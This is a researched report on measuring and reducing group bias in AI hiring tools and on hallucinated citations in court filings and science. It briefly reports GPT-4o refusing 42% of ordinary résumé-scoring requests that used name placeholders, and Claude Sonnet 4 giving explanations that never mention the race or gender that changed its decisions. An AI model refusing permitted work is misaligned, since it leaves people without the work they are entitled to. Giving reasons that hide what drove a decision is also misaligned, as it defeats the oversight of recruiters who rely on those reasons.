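Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths. But the z-score is only 1.6, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 2.3 and the position would show adverse impact.

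Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.525/0.583, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Pymetrics' researchers had reported a similar result in 2023.

### Testing each position separately

American guidelines apply the test job by job, because a pooled figure can hide opposite disparities. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures, and 100 applicants from each group for each job, the results might look like this:

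| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 40% | 56% | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 53% | 0.94 |

The pooled ratio is comfortably above 0.8, but a Black applicant for the finance job gets no benefit from the warehouse model.

Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and found it in 136 of them (17.6%). With hundreds of tests, some significant gaps will appear by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, under which no more than about 5% of the positive results should be false alarms. That left 82 positions (10.6%). After the same correction, they found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) and against white applicants in 4 of 877.

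The 82 positions received 25.87% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The Stanford summary rounds the first figure to 26% and mistakenly describes it as a share of applicants.) If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

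After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions.

Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.4%. Part of that increase may come from the method. The impact ratio compares each group with the group that did best, and splitting applicants into more, smaller groups makes it more likely that one of them has a very high rate by chance.

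### What an impact ratio leaves out

Unlike a name swap, the impact ratio doesn't compare equally qualified people. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, or on how well the games predict performance. They therefore couldn't tell whether a low ratio meant that a model wrongly rejected capable Black applicants, or that it measured a relevant skill in which the applicants for that position happened to differ.

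For the same reason, it is hard to say whether human recruiters would have done better. In an earlier study, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design, so this figure and the 10.6% measure different things.

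A low ratio doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law either. If the test serves a business need, the case often depends on whether a less discriminatory test would have served it equally well, which the researchers couldn't determine.

The data are also incomplete because 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the analysis, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applications. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race tend to get different scores from those who don't.

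The records also come from one company and end in 2022, before employers could use ChatGPT-style models to read résumés. They are good evidence that a vendor's average can hide disparities, but they don't show how large the disparities are in newer products.

### People rejected for every position

Most people in the data (84%) applied for only one position. Those who applied for several were rejected for all of them more often than chance would predict:

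| Positions applied for | People | Rejected for all | Expected if each position rejected 41.8% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the average rejection rate by itself. Bommasani and colleagues used a better baseline, calculated from each position's actual rejection rate, because people who apply often might choose more selective jobs. The observed rate was still higher than this baseline at every number of applications. But few people applied for ten positions, so the 4% is only about 21 people.

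Repeated rejections happened partly because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. An applicant who played badly once would have the same results used in every application during that period. Also, 42 models served more than one employer, so someone could apply to two companies and get the same score from the same model. That was rare, and most of the repeated rejections came from different models that scored the same games in similar ways.

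Even good recruiters who never share information can be expected to reject some of the same applicants, because they would all turn down a person who can't do the job. To see whether the shared vendor made a difference, the researchers looked at the 83,000 fictitious applications, which had gone to companies without a common screening system. The share of those applicants rejected everywhere was about what chance would predict.

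This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which left employers with little to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, so any sensible system would give them somewhat correlated results across employers. The excess in the pymetrics data is real, but nobody can say how much of it comes from employers sharing a vendor.

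The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models to see what would have happened if they had applied everywhere. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Because people don't apply for that many jobs, a second simulation used only models linked to each person's real applications by shared applicants. In that simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

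### Does a shared algorithm wrong anyone?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that sharing an algorithm doesn't leave more people without work. Suppose two employers have one job each, and three people, A, B and C, apply to both. If both employers use the same algorithm, and it ranks A first, B second and C third, the first employer hires A, the second hires B, and C is left without a job. With two different algorithms, someone other than C might miss out, but it would still be one person, because there are only two jobs.

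Hedden and Raghavan argue that whether sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group is shut out depends on what the algorithms are like. A single algorithm seems likely to be worse for minorities, since one algorithm is more likely to rank a whole group last than dozens are. But people can also miss out without being ranked last by anyone. If each employer has a different favourite, a candidate who comes second on every list gets nothing. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing does make it more likely that a whole group is shut out if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another.

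Hedden and Raghavan's argument assumes that employers rank everyone and work down the list until they have filled their jobs. The pymetrics models mostly gave a pass or a fail, and someone who narrowly failed didn't move up when a stronger candidate took another job. Hedden and Raghavan think this matters little, because passing a first screening is of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. They are probably right about the total number of people left without work, but it still matters to an applicant whether the same people lose out each time. They answer that any decent algorithm would take account of new experience and qualifications, but the stored game results didn't reflect either.

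They are more convinced by the objection that several imperfect algorithms with unrelated errors can together choose better people than one shared algorithm can, even if the shared one is more accurate than any of the others. Employers could get much of the benefit by combining the algorithms into one, though Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is practical.

The argument concerns how many people miss out when employers share an algorithm. It doesn't excuse the disparities in the 82 positions, because an algorithm can be unfair to Black applicants however many employers use it.

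### What the law requires companies to test

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, which must calculate impact ratios. The city's guidance lets a vendor provide data from many employers, and its worked example appears to combine all of it. An audit of pymetrics that combined data this way would have reported the ratio of 0.90 and missed the 82 positions, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating impact ratios separately for each position. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect.

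The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software has also raised the question of whether to pool results. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

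In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider ones covering race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

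These are reasonable grounds for testing each employer's use of the software separately, but they don't show that any of those uses is fair. If the judge agrees with Workday, applicants would have to pursue the age claim individually, and a single applicant rarely has the data to calculate an impact ratio. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and the court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminates.

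American law may also become less demanding. A 2025 executive order cast doubt on whether companies should be liable for disparate impact at all, and Bommasani and colleagues say its effect on employment law is still unclear. Some states are making their laws stricter. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

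The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, so it places duties on the companies that build them and those that use them. Builders must, for example, examine their training data for possible biases. The Act has no numerical standard like the four-fifths rule. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring, until December 2027 at the latest.

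### Invented citations in court

Court filings have become an important source of evidence on hallucination, because lawyers must cite earlier decisions and anyone with access to the records can check whether those decisions exist. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

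Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world. It generally includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

This number can't be turned into an error rate, because it depends on at least three things:

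recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with invented material × share that a court catches and reports

Suppose people write 100,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% of them contain an invented citation, and courts report a quarter of those. That makes 500 recorded cases. The next year there are 200,000 such filings, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts report 40% of those. The count rises to 800, even though the error rate has halved.

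The counts vary. In June 2026 Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 cases and 797 cases respectively, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). None of the three counts includes invented citations that nobody noticed.

The records also don't reliably show who makes the most mistakes. About 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves, and the rest involved lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) found a similar share, 64%, among 100 confirmed or suspected British cases, but warns that these figures don't establish which group has the higher error rate. People without a lawyer might use AI more often, for example, or judges might check their citations more carefully.

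The count has been falling recently. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, especially as AI use in legal work seems to be growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

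But the fall may have other causes. People may be checking citations more carefully before they file them, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. The total also depends on the effort of one man, Charlotin, who said in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

To measure an error rate, researchers need to know how many citations a model produced in total. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or attached the wrong case name to a reference. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Over the same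 period, the number of recorded court filings with invented citations grew every year, even while the error rate was falling.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, which alone can increase the number of flawed filings. If 1.23% of citations are invented, independently of one another, a document with 10 citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one invented citation, and a document with 20 has a 22% chance.

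These rates leave out subtler errors, such as citing a real case for a claim it doesn't support. They also predate the current models, and nobody has yet repeated the test on those.

### Invented references in science

Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can count all the references and not just the ones that caused trouble. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against databases of publications. Some real references fail such a check because the title is garbled or the source is obscure, so the researchers used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase since then as hallucination. If 1% of references failed before and 1.4% fail now, about 0.4% are probably invented, although the method can't show which ones.

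These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references invented |
|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed journal articles) | 0.27% |

At that pace, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few, which suggests that many authors accept a model's suggestions without checking all of them. Invented references were more common in fields where the writing showed more signs of AI use (correlation 0.44), which is evidence, but not proof, that language models caused the increase.

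The percentages are much lower than a model's own error rate, because people still find many references themselves and remove some of the false ones. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that language models generated were invented. Invented references that get into a paper tend to stay there. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

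The invented references also disproportionately credited men and researchers who were already prominent. When the named author of an invented arXiv reference was a real person, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. Male names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points, though Zhao and colleagues describe the evidence on gender as suggestive. They found signs that the real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent researchers, which a check for invented titles would not detect.

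## Trials of methods that reduce group bias

Developers can try to reduce group bias by changing a model's training data, its training goal or the cut-offs for its decisions. With language models, they can also add instructions, hide applicants' names, train the model further or edit its internal activations. In tests on census data, setting a separate cut-off for each group did at least as well as more complicated methods, but American law forbids this in employment tests. In simulated hiring, instructions not to discriminate often failed, while editing the activations of four models removed most of the bias.

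### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training, so that group membership no longer predicts the outcome. Each case gets a weight that depends on its group, g, and its outcome, y:

w(g, y) = P(g)P(y) / P(g, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of cases that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it.

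Suppose a company has records of 100 applicants, 50 each from groups A and B, and its managers hired 20 from group A and 10 from group B. Each person hired from group A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2, or 0.75.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Group A, rejected | 30 | 1.17 | 35 |
| Group B, hired | 10 | 1.50 | 15 |
| Group B, rejected | 40 | 0.88 | 35 |

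After weighting, both groups have a hiring rate of 30%.

Reweighting can work when deleting race doesn't. In the earlier example with two postcodes, deleting race left about half of the gap. Reweighting makes the hiring rate 41% in both postcodes, so postcode no longer helps to predict who was hired. Real data would be less tidy, because the weights balance whole groups rather than, for example, applicants with the same qualifications. The developers need each person's race to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't need it to score new applicants.

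Reweighting assumes that the difference between the groups is a fault in the records. If a disease really is twice as common in one group, reweighting removes that difference from the training data, and the model will underestimate that group's risk.

### Adding fairness to the training goal

Developers can also add a penalty for differences between groups to the error that training normally minimises:

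training goal = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ gives the gap more weight. Developers can also set a constraint, such as a maximum gap of five percentage points, and have the algorithm find the most accurate model that satisfies it.

The penalty can make the model's decisions much worse if the model lacks the information it needs. In the earlier example, electricians in the majority can work alone after six years and those in the minority after four, but the model has to use one cut-off for everyone. Suppose the gap is the difference between the groups in the share of capable electricians the model rejects.

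| Years required | Mistakes | Gap | Mistakes + 1 × gap | Mistakes + 5 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180 | 0 points | 180 | 180 |
| 5 | 100 | 17 points | 117 | 183 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 points | 53 | 187 |

When λ is 1, the lowest total is still at six years, so the penalty doesn't change the cut-off. When λ is 5, the cut-off drops to four years, and the model accepts every capable electrician but also 180 people who aren't ready.

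In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested methods that reduce group bias. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data, to predict outcomes such as income and employment. The best methods that changed the training goal gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than two methods that altered the data, neither of which was reweighting. But training a model with one of the best methods took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

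### Searching among equally accurate models

Many models can be about equally accurate on the same task but make different predictions about the same individuals, so developers can look for one with a smaller disparity between groups. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, calculated how much such a search could reduce the disparity.

Some methods for reducing group bias start from the most accurate model possible and change its least certain decisions. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 400 of them women, and the model rejects 40 women who each have a 45% chance of repaying. Rejecting each of these women is right 55% of the time and approving her is right 45% of the time, so each change reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.1 on average. Approving all 40 raises the women's approval rate by 10 percentage points and lowers overall accuracy by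 only 0.4 points. In general, changing the decision for someone whose chance of a positive outcome is p reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|.

On two datasets, one about German borrowers and one about health, this method could remove the whole gap in selection rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. On a third, about income, accuracy fell by slightly more than two points. The "models" in the search are just lists of decisions, which ordinary training might not produce, so these figures show what is possible in principle. Choosing a model for accuracy alone usually gave a much less fair result.

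When the search removed the gap in the German data, it changed the decisions for a larger share of women (11.6%) than men (3.3%). There were fewer women, so changing one woman's decision moved her group's average more than changing one man's moved his.

A company might run such a search to protect itself in court, where a plaintiff can point to a less discriminatory model that serves the business equally well.

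But good figures on existing data don't prove that a less discriminatory model exists. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe a rule that selects only the people with good outcomes in a company's old data, but selects everyone in the new data. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. They argue that courts must judge whether an alternative would work on future applicants, which requires a standard of reasonableness as well as measurements. They also prove that finding a fairer model is computationally intractable in general, though they expect this to matter little in practice. In some of their tests, randomly generated alternatives reduced disparities on new data without making the model perform worse.

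The legal pressure to search has weakened. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as have other federal agencies, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). In October 2026 two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in its fair-lending rules. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) is the announcement by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

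### Separate cut-offs for each group

Developers can also keep the model as it is and change how they turn its scores into decisions. If the electricians' employer required six years' experience from the majority and four from the minority, it would make no mistakes.

With one cut-off per group, developers can usually equalise one measure, such as selection rates or false-negative rates. Equalising both error rates often requires chance as well. Suppose a model selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in group A, but 70% and 30% in group B. If the developers replace a third of group A's decisions with coin tosses, its rates also become 70% and 30%. The error rates are now equal, but group B is no better off and group A is worse off. (This is a particularly crude way to do it, and adjusting the cut-offs as well may cost less.)

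Cruz and Hardt found that setting separate cut-offs for each group matched or beat every other method they tested, at every level of equality in error rates. Some fairness methods start from a more accurate model than others, so to compare them fairly, Cruz and Hardt reset the cut-offs of every trained model to maximise accuracy. They then took the single most accurate model and adjusted its cut-offs to reach each level of equality. They tested the methods only on data in tables, not on images or text.

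Despite this evidence, American employers can't simply adopt the method. The U.S. Code (2011) makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban, which Congress added in 1991, also covers adjusting the scores. In lending and housing, a rule that explicitly uses race could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

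The ban also limits what an employer can learn from the search by Dai and colleagues. To equalise selection rates, their method reverses the least certain rejections in one group and the least certain approvals in the other, which in effect gives each group its own cut-off. An employer would need a model that achieves a similar result without knowing the applicant's group. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far developers may use group membership even while building a model.

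### Telling a language model not to discriminate

The easiest way to reduce bias in a language model is to instruct it not to discriminate, and even an employer that can't change the model can do this. Studies from 2023 found that simple instructions removed most of the race and gender bias in hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether those results held in more realistic conditions.

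Researchers gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest race and gender, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a detailed statement about fair hiring. In the simple version of the test, the instructions seemed to work, and interview rates differed between groups by about two percentage points or less.

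The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models gave brief reasons first, but came back when the researchers also told them to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for single combinations of model, instruction and company details.

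The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on otherwise identical résumés. It listed a mostly military and government background as a concern for both, but cited Williams's long experience as outweighing it. A recruiter who read only one of the explanations would have little reason to suspect bias.

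Newer models have the same problem, at least in one Japanese test. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 Japanese-style résumés under women's and men's names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under women's names. When the prompt told the models to disregard name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording of this instruction, so another might work better.

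Giving a model a fair-minded role doesn't reliably reduce bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, mostly older or small, to estimate salaries from men's and women's versions of résumés. Some prompts described the model as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure, and others as a senior expert with formal fairness training. In both roles, every model gave higher estimates for the men's versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The expert role made the gap larger in some models and smaller in others.

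*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested hiring decisions by models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Asking for an explanation made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, but did not consistently reduce bias. A statement about diversity and inclusion did not consistently reduce it either.

### Hiding names

Removing names looks much more effective in the Japanese test, where software replaced each name with a placeholder and the women's advantage almost vanished. The test's design guaranteed this result, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name and became identical once it was removed. (The models still scored about 17% of these identical pairs differently, which is random error.) The test confirms that the name caused the gap, but it can't show what would happen with real résumés, which contain other signs of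 gender.

GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so an employer who hides names should check that the model still completes the task.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether models can infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. They wrote 100 such résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. The models identified both ethnicity and gender with high accuracy. Languages revealed ethnicity, while activities and hobbies mostly revealed gender.

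The 18 models in the hiring test also ranked résumés differently depending on the variant. Those with signs of a Chinese man ranked highest most often, and those with signs of an Indian or Malay applicant tended to rank lowest. Some activities could matter to an employer, since a robotics club may suggest technical interest. But when only the stated language differed, the Chinese version still ranked highest most often in all four models the researchers checked, although none of the jobs required a particular language. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose obvious, stereotyped clues, so the test shows that models can react to proxies but doesn't measure how often they do so in practice.

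In the scoring version of this test, signs of being a man were an advantage in all four ethnic groups, while in the Japanese test a woman's name was an advantage. If both results hold for the same model, hiding the name could remove an advantage for women and leave clues that favour men. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different résumés and mostly different models, but it is a good reason to retest a system after removing the names.

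An applicant's wording can have a similar effect. Keita and colleagues gave the men's résumés terms such as "technical lead" and the women's terms such as "people manager", then swapped the terms on 300 résumés. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Hiding names would not remove the part of the gap due to wording, although a recruiter might reasonably think some of those terms describe different skills.

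### Further training and overcorrection

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. To reduce bias, developers could train the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and reward equal scores. This changes the model's weights, so it doesn't require an instruction in every prompt, but the model may learn to be fair only in cases like the examples.

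A remedy overcorrects when it replaces one group's disadvantage with another's. In *Monocultural Biases*, post-training had a similar effect on IBM's Granite 4, which went from disfavoring Black applicants to slightly favoring them.

Several research teams suspect that overcorrection also explains why so many language models favour women. The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found always favoured women and Black applicants. Hoffstedde and colleagues found smaller gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 than in the three Western commercial models. They think differences in training may be the reason, but the models also differ in many other ways.

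Karvonen and Marks ruled out the simple explanation that phrases in Meta's description of its culture about welcoming people from all backgrounds had encouraged the models to favour minorities. When they deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same.

Anti-bias prompts may also go wrong by making models prefer women instead of treating everyone equally. Most of the older models tested by Gerszberg and colleagues were more likely to hire women but offered them lower pay. The prompts worked best on pay, the one question where men had the advantage, which fits this explanation, but the results were too inconsistent to settle whether it is right. Under one of these prompts, one model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men, which a developer would count as a success if they checked only whether women's results had improved.

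### Editing a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. Researchers can treat a model's activations for each token as a point in space and look for a direction that separates texts about one group from texts about another.

To find the direction for race, they recorded the average activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, then subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the result so that a few highly variable numbers wouldn't dominate, and set its length to 1. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, the method changes its activations, v, as follows:

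v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, and v · u measures how far the activations, v, lie along it. The target value, b, is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 4 and 2, b is 3. The edit then moves activations that measure 5 back by 2 and activations that measure 1 forward by 2, so every résumé ends up at 3. The part of the activations at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers made this edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token.

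They used the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, which could no longer give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four models the researchers tested, usually to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. They found the directions using a separate set of short, artificial texts, and the method still worked on real résumés. It also worked when they removed the names and signalled race through membership of a university's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. Unlike hiding names, it can therefore reduce the effect of at least some proxies.

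The costs varied between models. Scores on the MMLU exam give a rough idea of the effect on general ability:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Applicants accepted before | Applicants accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

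The last two columns come from the realistic test, where the models were biased before the edit. Karvonen and Marks think the changes in acceptance mainly reflect correcting that bias, but this seems unlikely to explain all of the change in Gemma-3 12B. Raising white applicants to the same rate as Black applicants would close an 11-point gap but raise the average by only 5.5 points. Even if there were an equally large gender gap, closing it the same way would bring the total rise to 11 points, but the actual rise was 13.5. The edit probably made this model more lenient as well as fairer. In the simple test, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points.

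Other work gives the general approach some support. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who edited how two small models represented race. The edits cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt changed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that models have an internal direction for expertise, and that moving activations along it changes how often they recommend hiring someone. Internal signals that affect hiring decisions also differed between demographic groups, even where the decisions themselves didn't clearly differ. A model whose decisions pass a bias test may therefore still have internal differences between groups that could matter in another setting.

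Editing requires access to a model's internals, so an employer can edit an open-weight model, but only the developer could edit a model such as GPT-4o or Claude. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open models, and only for bias between Black and white applicants and between women and men. Age, disability and other characteristics would each need their own directions and tests.

### Test scores and hiring decisions

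Cruz and Hardt measured gaps in predictions on standard datasets, as did Dai and colleagues, so neither trial involved real decisions about jobs or loans. Their results are enough to compare how much accuracy each method loses, but they do not show how staff would use the predictions. The trials with language models come closer to real use because they recorded scores, salaries or interview decisions. None of the trials compared the chosen applicants' later performance at work.

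A good result on one test can also disappear when the test changes slightly, as happened when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer. A benchmark such as BBQ resembles a real hiring decision even less than those tests do.

Evidence from real hiring is scarcer. Some pymetrics models still showed adverse impact after the company tried to remove their bias. The changes may have helped, but measuring how much would require also scoring the same applicants with the models from before the changes.

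## Trials of methods that reduce hallucination

Remedies for hallucination are easier to test than remedies for group bias, because most hallucination test questions have a right answer. Developers can have a model answer several times and take a vote, train it to abstain, give it documents to read, or check its claims with a program or another model. Voting removes some random errors but can't fix a wrong answer that the model repeats. Training a model to abstain has greatly reduced wrong answers in some trials, but the model usually gives fewer right answers too. Providing documents or checking claims can correct repeated errors, but only if the source or tool is right.

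### Voting among one model's answers

In the simplest method, known as self-consistency, the software asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness, and returns the most common final answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 60% of independent tries. The majority of five tries is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

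(There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five tries are right, and 5 ways to choose which four are.) More tries help further only if the model is right more than half the time.

| Right on a single try | Right by majority of 5 | Right by majority of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 5% |
| 0% (same wrong answer every time) | 0% | 0% |

When a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, the right one will win the vote once enough answers are sampled. In an early success for the method, voting over 40 answers raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

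Voting had less favourable results on harder questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 answers from each of two small models to all 198 questions in GPQA's hardest set. Voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose because the average gain was larger than the average loss.

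Those percentages make voting look worse than it is, because they count every loss, however small. But they do show an unwelcome side effect. If a model is right on 40% of tries and gives the same wrong answer on the rest, voting over many tries turns a random error into a systematic one, and asking again will no longer reveal it.

Bahuguna used the agreement among a model's first eight answers to decide where voting would help, but the result was no more accurate than voting on everything. Althoubi gave confident answers more weight in the vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote, mostly because the weighted vote picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

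Voting is also hard to use when a model takes actions instead of answering questions. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions often can't be undone. For example, an agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back and try four more times.

### Voting among different models

A majority vote among several models can correct one model's repeated error if the others don't share it. In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models without internet access on questions that legal experts had reviewed (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). On the 305 multiple-choice questions, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which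 one.

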